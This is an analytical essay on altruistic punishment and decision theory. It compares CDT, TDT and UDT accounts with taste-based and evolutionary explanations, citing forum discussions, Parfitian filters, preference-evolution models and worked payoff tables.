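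They also use the study against the signalling account. Someone who wants to advertise a commitment to fairness should be keen to punish a dictator who was generous to them and mean to a stranger, since nobody could mistake this for revenge. Participants punished less in that case. The objection has some force, but these punishers had no later partner to impress, unlike those in Jordan and colleagues' experiments. Jordan and colleagues think that signalling motives work through emotions such as moral outrage and may carry over into anonymous settings. That would explain why people punish without an audience, but it also makes the account hard to refute with anonymous experiments. The two accounts are compatible, since people may punish both to protect themselves and to look trustworthy.

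The punishment in the first study was too weak to make fairness profitable. Of the 119 participants, 65 would have spent something to punish a dictator who kept all $10, and 18 of those would have spent their whole $5. These counts imply that a dictator who kept everything could expect to end up with between $5.33 and $7.70, depending on how much the other 47 spent. An equal split would have left the dictator with at most $5, so a dictator interested only in money would have kept it all.

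### Motives and decision procedures

Experiments like these can distinguish motives, because a punisher who fears for their own safety responds to different facts from one who wants a good reputation. They provide much less evidence about decision theory, because both accounts explain punishment by its benefits to the punisher, either now or in the conditions under which the motive evolved. A person who punishes out of outrage has a preference for punishing, and CDT would recommend the same act to anyone with that preference.

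The five bystanders show how complete the overlap can be. Suppose they follow CDT and choose independently, but each gives every other bystander's losses a weight w compared with its own. Punishing then prevents a loss that the bystander values at 10 + 40w instead of 10, so the equilibrium condition is

10(1 + 4w)(1 − p)⁴ = 3.

This is the earlier condition with w in place of ρ. A bystander who punishes 44 per cent of the time may be selfish and think there is an even chance that any other bystander reasons as it does, or it may follow CDT and care half as much about the others as about itself. We could not distinguish these two explanations from any record of how often people punish in this game.

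An experimenter could try to change ρ without changing w. Participants might play the bystander game once with random strangers and once with four people who had answered a long series of earlier questions exactly as they had. A TDT player would have a reason to punish more often in the second game, but a selfish CDT player would not, unless it expected the others to act differently in that game. People may also care more about those who resemble them, so the experimenter would have to measure that separately, perhaps with choices like those Krasnow and colleagues gave their dictators.

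Even a clear result would show only how people reason, and people can reason badly. If everybody stayed at 0.26 when matched with near-copies, a defender of TDT could say that they were all losing 3 when they could have lost 1.8. A defender of CDT could reply that each of them had chosen correctly given what the others did. Experiments are more useful for measuring the quantities that go into the calculation, such as how many offenders respond to punishment and how many other people will punish. A UDT agent living among the participants in these studies would need those figures to decide whether to punish anyone.

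## Does punishment follow from the decision theory or have to be added?

A responder that punishes as a matter of policy and one that punishes because it enjoys revenge can behave alike for a long time. An agent's designer still has to choose whether to build in punishment or rely on the decision theory to recommend it wherever it is worthwhile.

### Splicing and emergence

Each side in the 2010 thread *I ignore all threats of blackmail* wrote only a line or so, so readers have to infer their premises. The argument for splicing seems to start from a blackmailer that doubts whether its victim follows TDT or UDT but makes a threat anyway. If the victim ignores the threat, the worst that happens to the blackmailer is having to carry it out. If blackmailers expected retaliation, a wrong guess would hurt them more, and fewer would take the risk. The punishment would be altruistic because later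 victims would get most of the benefit. A vengeful temper is also easier to recognise than a decision theory, since people who have never heard of UDT can still be wary of someone who always gets even. So a designer who wants the deterrent should add the retaliation directly.

The argument for deriving punishment from a timeless theory is that the theory already takes other agents' predictions into account. If being a punisher is worth the losses, the theory will recommend punishing, and adding punishment is redundant. If it isn't, an agent with punishment built in will do worse than one without.

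This second argument works for UDT but less well for TDT, because a TDT agent may lose its motive to punish once it has updated on being cheated. The splice could supply that motive.

Even for UDT, the argument assumes that a policy of punishing is equally visible to offenders whether the agent derived it or had it built in. In the visibility model, if offenders see the policy of a responder in a lenient population 20 per cent of the time, the responder gets −7.8 by punishing and −7 by being lenient, so UDT recommends leniency. Suppose that a built-in urge to punish shows in the responder's behaviour and raises its visibility to 40 per cent. Punishing then yields −6.5, which is better than leniency. A UDT agent that could alter itself would therefore give itself the urge, so in a sense the built-in urge would also follow from the decision theory.

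The third commenter in the thread, who found "emergent" too vague to explain anything, accepted that altruistic punishment could happen if it was the right option but thought TDT should not single it out in advance. A victim of the mistaken blackmailer could also ignore the blackmailer, retaliate some of the time, or retaliate only against blackmailers that should have known better. In the two-stage game, always punishing, punishing two thirds of the time, and never punishing were each best in some population. The commenter's caution therefore seems right, and it is a reason not to build punishment into an agent without first considering whom the agent will meet.

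### What a designer could add

Adding a preference for punishing, like the one worth 5 in the two-stage game, would fix the most cases. A CDT responder with this preference punishes at the last move. A TDT responder with it still has a motive to punish after updating, because the motive no longer depends on what the offender predicted.

However, the strength of the taste is fixed, while the value of deterrence varies. An offender can escape punishment by raising the responder's loss from punishing above 5, perhaps by hiding behind people the responder doesn't want to hurt. In the population with r = 0.5 and s = 0.2, a UDT responder would accept a loss of up to 25. The taste also gives the responder a reason to invite small offences. The responder gains 5 − 3 = 2 from each punishment, so it would rather be cheated than left alone if the offence does less than 2 in harm. An enemy could also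 get the responder to hurt a third party by framing that party for an offence.

A fixed rule of punishing anyone who cheats, without working out whether it is worthwhile, removes the ceiling of 5. The rule is easy to state, and others can check whether the agent has followed it. But somebody has to define cheating in advance, and people can then harm the agent in ways the definition doesn't cover, or trick a rival into doing something it does cover. Without a ceiling, the agent must also punish an offender who has arranged for it to lose 5,000 by doing so, whereas a UDT agent would accept that loss only where stubborn offenders were extremely rare. And the rule doesn't help a CDT agent that can still choose whether to obey it, because after the cheating it would choose not to.

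As a third addition, the participant who described the mistaken blackmailer suggested that an agent could follow a more conventional theory one time in 10,000 and TDT or UDT otherwise. Two sides that misread each other's motives might get stuck in a "local minima", an arrangement that is bad for both but that no small change improves, and the occasional switch could let the agent escape it.

Such rare lapses would not weaken deterrence in the two-stage game, where the probability of punishment only has to exceed two thirds. They would hardly encourage the blackmailer with the same payoffs either, since it gains 10 if the victim pays and loses 3 if it carries out the threat. But a blackmailer that stood to gain more than about 30,000 would find it worth trying. An agent trapped in a feud in which it lost 3 a round would also escape slowly, after 10,000 rounds on average and a loss of about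 30,000. If the chance of a lapse were one in 100, the agent would escape after 100 rounds on average, but blackmail would be worth trying for a gain of only about 300. An opponent that could see which theory the agent was using would wait for the lapse.

A UDT agent with a source of randomness can already choose a policy of occasional lapses, and will do so if that policy has the highest expected utility under its prior. The mixture can therefore help only if the prior or the theory is mistaken. Guarding against such mistakes is sensible, but nobody in the thread explained how to choose the probability.

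### Parfitian filters

People punish without doing any of these calculations. SilasBarta's *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010) gives the fullest account of how they might still be following something like a timeless theory. The post starts with a version of Parfit's hitchhiker in which Omega, a perfect predictor, rescues the traveller only if it predicts that he will give it one cent after he recovers, so any traveller who wakes up in safety is one who will pay. SilasBarta calls such a situation a Parfitian filter, because it lets through only minds that will act for a benefit they have already received.

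Natural selection is supposed to be a filter of this kind. Parents sacrifice a great deal to look after their children, and minds without that disposition would not have been passed on. In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to Omega, and the mind that survives from one generation to the next corresponds to the traveller.

The post takes its main distinction from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. In a causal means–end link, a choice brings about a goal in the future. In a subjunctive, or acausal, means–end link, whether the goal is achieved depends on the choice even though the choice doesn't cause it. Choosing an ice-cream flavour involves only causal links. But if eating one's favourite flavour would shorten a stranger's life, an ideal agent would recognise that others in the same position will choose as it does, and for the same reason. Drescher argues that people tend to call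 an action ethical when the agent implicitly recognises acausal links, and selfish when the agent recognises only causal ones.

SilasBarta uses this to defend people whom psychologists have accused of rationalising. Joshua Greene's dissertation reviews experiments in which people justify a moral verdict by citing consequences that the experimenter has designed the case to exclude. When challenged, they keep the verdict and say they just know the act is wrong. Greene concludes that they rely too much on poor intuitions. SilasBarta replies that if the best choice sometimes causes no future benefit, a person who chooses it won't be able to name one. Evolution could have produced the tendency to choose well in such cases long before anyone could examine it. SilasBarta adds that not everyone who falls back on a moral principle is choosing well.

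A punisher is in the same position when asked what good the punishment will do now. In a passage the post quotes, Drescher suggests that people who don't recognise an acausal link for what it is experience it as a sense that others inherently deserve to be treated well or, in the case of retribution, badly. On this view, a person carrying out a deterrent policy experiences it as a feeling that the cheat deserves to suffer. Drescher speculates that natural selection favoured minds that act on means–end links without requiring them to be causal.

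In a later discussion, SilasBarta applied the idea to criminal law. People refrain from crime if they correctly expect society to punish them even when punishment is expensive and has plainly failed to deter them. That expectation can be correct only if society does punish in such cases. In an example from the same discussion, a president announces that refusing to pay taxes is no longer a crime. Earlier prison sentences would immediately stop deterring people, because deterrence depends on the punishment people expect rather than the punishments they have witnessed.

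### Preferences and honest faces

The post explains the traveller who pays in two ways. Either he values Omega's having the money, or he cares only about himself but has a decision theory that could get through the filter. It offers the same two kinds of explanation for parents who care for children and prisoners who won't betray an accomplice. SilasBarta calls the explanations "observationally equivalent" and prefers the second each time, because it doesn't assume an extra value. The corresponding explanations of a punisher are that he wants cheats to suffer, or that he wants only to avoid being cheated but his ancestors survived among cheats because they were disposed to punish.

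A commenter called Perplexed rejected this and preferred to assume that evolution had left people with an ordinary, more or less rational decision theory, but had changed what they want and given them body language that makes them bad at lying. Perplexed's hitchhiker promises to pay, and the driver, who is not omniscient, judges from his manner that he probably means it. Once in town, the hitchhiker pays because he would dislike breaking his promise more than losing the money. Each step is rational by textbook economic standards. Perplexed didn't think human morality required anything new, but left open whether artificial agents might.

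Punishment fits this account easily. Responders have evolved a desire for revenge and facial expressions that reveal it, and potential offenders who see those expressions stay honest. This is close to Frank's theory of anger.

Perplexed added that experiments on people's choices can measure a preference for their children's welfare, but that it would be hard even in principle to measure a purely selfish preference combined with an unusual decision theory. SilasBarta answered that a choice never reveals a unique set of values. Someone who reaches for an apple instead of an orange may prefer apples, or may have no preference and think that reaching for the apple is more likely to succeed. TDT is like the second case, because it leaves an agent's values unchanged and changes the probabilities the agent assigns to the results of its acts. SilasBarta's reply is fair for any single choice, but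 an experimenter could soon tell the two people apart by putting both fruits within easy reach.

The appeal to simplicity is weaker than it looks. Another participant pointed out that we should expect evolution to produce creatures with complicated values, so a creature with only one value might be more surprising than one with several. A second critic doubted that any decision theory proposed so far would make a wholly selfish parent care for a child. A third thought the post didn't need a decision theory that would make people pursue their genes' interests, since the simple fact that valuing some things helped those genes spread could explain why people value them.

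When asked which decision theories get through a Parfitian filter, SilasBarta also conceded that only the resulting act matters, which helps Perplexed's case. A traveller gets through whether he pays out of honour, gratitude, fear of hellfire, or a liking for giving money to beings such as Omega. Some of these are preferences of the kind Perplexed had in mind. If the filter responds only to what people would do, it can't favour a decision theory over a preference that leads to the same act.

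### Where the two explanations part

One commenter found a case where the explanations differ, even if they agree in all the usual ones, by imagining Nomega, a predictor that was never in the desert and never gave anyone a lift. A traveller who pays because of the acausal link has no reason to pay Nomega. So if parents make sacrifices for their children although their own parents made none for them, a preference for the children's welfare explains this better. SilasBarta agreed, as far as the commenter's point was clear, and said that the first caring parent in a species must have been such a case, the result of a random change in its psychology.

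For punishment, the equivalent of Nomega is an offender whose cheating never depended on what the responder would do, such as a newly arrived stranger who doesn't know that anyone here punishes cheating. A UDT responder that can identify such offenders lets them go, because punishing them prevents nothing. A CDT responder with a taste for punishing punishes them too, because it enjoys hurting them as much as it enjoys hurting other offenders. But if other offenders can pass as strangers, a UDT responder may have to punish strangers as well.

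The explanations also make different predictions when a population is too stubborn to deter. With r = 0.05 and s = 0.9, UDT recommends leniency, but the taste for punishment is just as strong.

A punishment that nobody could have foreseen is a clearer test of whether punishment follows from the decision theory. Suppose that, after the cheating, the responder discovers a new way of hurting the offender. If people could have anticipated a general policy of using whatever means turned up, that policy might have deterred some of them, and a responder using UDT could have reason to follow it. But if no offender could have anticipated this, the punishment brings a loss and no benefit, and the responder would carry it out only if it had a taste for punishing or a rule that required it.

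A UDT responder sometimes punishes when a responder with a taste for punishment would not. Suppose punishing lowers the responder's payoff by 12. A responder who gets only 5 from enjoying it would rather not punish, and offenders who know this will cheat. A UDT responder in the population with r = 0.5 and s = 0.2 still punishes. The table gives each kind of responder's average payoff, excluding any enjoyment of punishing. The figures are calculated from the two-stage game and assume that responsive offenders can see what the responder would do.

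| Situation | UDT, no taste for punishing | CDT with a taste worth 5 | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half responsive, a fifth stubborn | punishes, −2.6 | punishes, −2.6 | punishes, −2.6 |
| Cheated by someone who could not have predicted the response | lets it go, −10 | punishes, −13 | punishes, −13 |
| One in twenty responsive, nine tenths stubborn | lets it go, −9.5 | punishes, −11.7 | punishes, −11.7 |
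| Cheated, then finds a punishment nobody could have foreseen | lets it go, −10 | punishes, −13 | punishes, −13 |
| As in the first row, but punishing costs 12 | punishes, −4.4 | lets it go, −7 | punishes, −4.4 |

An observer who saw only encounters like those in the first row could not tell the three responders apart. If natural selection acted only on payoffs like these, it would not favor any of the three over the others. The taste might then be the one that evolves, since it doesn't require anyone to estimate r and s.

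A defender of preferences can answer that a taste for revenge may have exceptions too. People often feel no anger towards someone who could not have known better, and players of the ultimatum game were more willing to accept a low offer when the proposer could not make a higher one. But to match UDT in every row, the taste would have to disappear when the offender could not have foreseen the punishment and among people who can't be deterred, and grow stronger when punishing hurt the punisher a lot but was still worthwhile as a policy. A preference with all these conditions is no longer the simpler explanation, because UDT produces the whole pattern from a single comparison of policies. If people's anger did not depend on most of these conditions, however, a plain taste for revenge would be the better explanation. We can test this by checking whether the exceptions people make follow the value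 of deterrence or something else, such as the offender's intentions.

### Passing the filter by deceit

SilasBarta's and Perplexed's arguments both depend on other people recognising the disposition. One critic objected that evolution consists mostly of arms races, in which each new signal is faked by some organism. On this view, any Parfitian filter will let through an organism that fools Omega, and that organism will do better than one that pays.

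Another participant replied that parenthood involves no Omega, so there is nobody to fool. A parent that only seemed to feed its young would leave no descendants. This also makes parental care a poor model for punishment, because natural selection acts on what parents do, while an offender has to judge a responder by how it seems. In the two-stage game, a successful bluffer gets −2 and a sincere punisher gets −2.6.

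Economists have studied the problem formally since the early 1990s, when Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, people choose according to their preferences but reproduce according to their material payoffs. A taste for revenge spreads if people who have it end up with more food or money than people who don't, whether or not they enjoy the revenge.

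Evolution usually favours preferences other than plain self-interest when people meet at random and know each other's preferences, but it leads back to self-interest when preferences are private. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed the second result in 2001, as did Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya in 2007.

The two-stage game shows how a taste for punishing would die out if others could not see it. With r = 0.5, s = 0.2 and no visibility, punishers average −2.6 and lenient responders −2 while more than two thirds of responders punish. Once fewer do, the averages fall to −9.1 and −7. If each responder's reproductive success is 100 plus its payoff, the share of punishers takes about 635 generations to fall from 99 per cent to two thirds, but only about 230 more to fall to 1 per cent. A society could therefore keep benefiting from an inherited taste for revenge long after the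 taste had stopped benefiting anyone who had it.

According to Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a strict Nash equilibrium, in which every player would lose by changing its strategy alone, can become unstable if players occasionally see each other's preferences. This may happen even if they see them very rarely, provided that they see them completely when they do. Unpunished cheating is a strict equilibrium in the two-stage game.

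This seems to conflict with the finding that a lone punisher in a lenient population needs a visibility of 0.32, but that punisher also punishes offenders who never saw its disposition, and loses 3 each time. A responder that wants to punish only offenders who did see it behaves like everyone else when unseen, so its advantage over a lenient responder is t(rh − sc), where t is its visibility. With t at only 0.01, the advantage is 0.01 × (5 − 0.6) = 0.044 per encounter. Selection would favour this taste at any visibility above zero, and, like UDT, the taste spares people who could not have predicted the response. By this arithmetic, evolution could arrive at something like UDT's policy by adjusting preferences alone. However, the responder has to know who has seen its disposition, and offenders who have seen it will want to pretend that they haven't.

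Pardo also found that if the signal people receive about each other's preferences is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, no matter how often people receive it. Frequent weak signals therefore don't have the same effect as a rare clear one. In the two-stage game, if a tenth of responders are punishers and a stern look is 1.1 times as common among them as among the others, an offender who sees the look raises their estimate of the probability of punishment from 10 per cent to about 11 per cent. The offender would hold back only if that estimate reached two thirds.

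This doesn't explain how preferences become visible in the first place. Larry Samuelson argued in 2001 that models of this kind would have to let the ability to observe preferences evolve as well. Heller and Mohlin do this in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2017), where individuals differ in both preferences and cognitive sophistication. Sophistication itself reduces fitness, but in some encounters it allows an individual to deceive a less sophisticated opponent about what it wants and intends. In the other encounters, both can see each other's preferences.

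Heller and Mohlin find that deceivers need not win, contrary to what the critic of Parfitian filters expected. An outcome in which people don't mix between acts is stable, essentially, if and only if it is an efficient Nash equilibrium. In such a stable state, everyone is equally good at deceiving, so nobody has an advantage and sophistication is a burden that brings no benefit. There are also stable states in which people do mix, where good and poor deceivers can coexist.

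This weakens the claim that a good faker can pass any filter, because it matters how much payoff a faker loses by faking and how many others have learned to do it. It may also help deterrence. Honesty backed by a willingness to punish is a Nash equilibrium in which the two players' payoffs add up to 0, compared with −6 when cheating goes unpunished. If people are offenders about as often as they are responders, everyone does better under honesty. However, it is unclear whether the theorem covers a game with two such different roles, and the willingness to punish is never tested when everyone is honest.

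### When kindness weakens the threat

Perplexed's account also has to allow for the other preferences that evolution has given people. Someone who cares about others is less tempted to cheat them, but is also less willing to punish them for cheating. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark warned in 1988 that people may see an altruist as a "softy" whose threats they needn't take seriously.

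*Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) studies this with a story about islanders who each sit in their own garden with a bottle of beer. They finish their drinks one at a time, and each can then walk to the bin, which is a varying distance away, or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. A thrown bottle does 1 unit of harm and the walk does between 0 and 1, so throwing always does more harm than walking. To prevent throwing, the islanders can threaten that everyone who finishes later will aim at the garden of anyone who throws.

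Suppose islanders give other people's welfare a weight θ compared with their own. Without any threats, an islander throws the bottle only if the disutility of the walk exceeds θ. Punishing also means throwing a bottle instead of walking, so the same comparison determines whether they punish willingly. If all distances are equally likely, 80 per cent of islanders are willing to punish when θ is 0.2, but only 40 per cent when θ is 0.6. The rest would rather walk to the bin than hit the culprit's garden, so they have to be threatened with punishment for not punishing.

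According to Povey, greater altruism has three effects. It makes people less tempted to do harm and less willing to punish. It also makes some punishments less severe, because an altruist minds a fine less if the money is spent on other people. Under fairly mild assumptions, these effects together make a litter-free island impossible once altruism is high enough. For a given level of impatience, there is a "Goldilocks" range of altruism, neither too low nor too high, in which nobody throws litter.

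A similar gap appears in the two-stage game. Suppose the offender and the responder each give the other's payoff a weight w, and the responder follows CDT and has a taste for punishing worth 5. Punishing makes the responder better off by 5 − 3 − 6w, so it punishes only if w is below one third. Cheating without being punished makes the offender better off by 4 − 10w, so the offender stays honest out of kindness only if w is above 0.4.

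| Weight on the other's payoff | Would the responder punish? | Does the offender cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Yes | No, because it fears punishment |
| Between 1/3 and 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Above 0.4 | No | No, because it cares about the responder |

When altruism is between one third and 0.4, people are too kind to punish but not kind enough to be honest. A society that became steadily kinder would have to pass through this range. Stark compared the growth of altruism to the rising of bread dough, which has to be gradual, and warned that a group might become worse off before it became better off. The severity effect is reversed in this game because punishment also harms the responder, so an offender who cares about the responder has an extra reason not to provoke it.

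A UDT responder with the same concern for the offender would not leave this gap. It counts the offender's lost gain of 4 against the policy, along with the 6 that each punished offender loses, so punishing is better when

r(10 − 4w) > s(3 + 6w).

With r = 0.5, s = 0.2 and w = 0.35, the left side is 4.3 and the right side is about 1, so the responder punishes and responsive offenders stay honest. It would still punish if it cared about the offender as much as about itself. The risk for a kind UDT responder is that offenders will judge it by its manner and wrongly expect it not to punish. Each responsive offender who does so behaves like a stubborn one. By the same arithmetic, the policy remains worthwhile until about 48 per cent of responsive offenders misjudge the responder. Beyond that point, it would do better not to punish cheating, unless it could become visibly vindictive.
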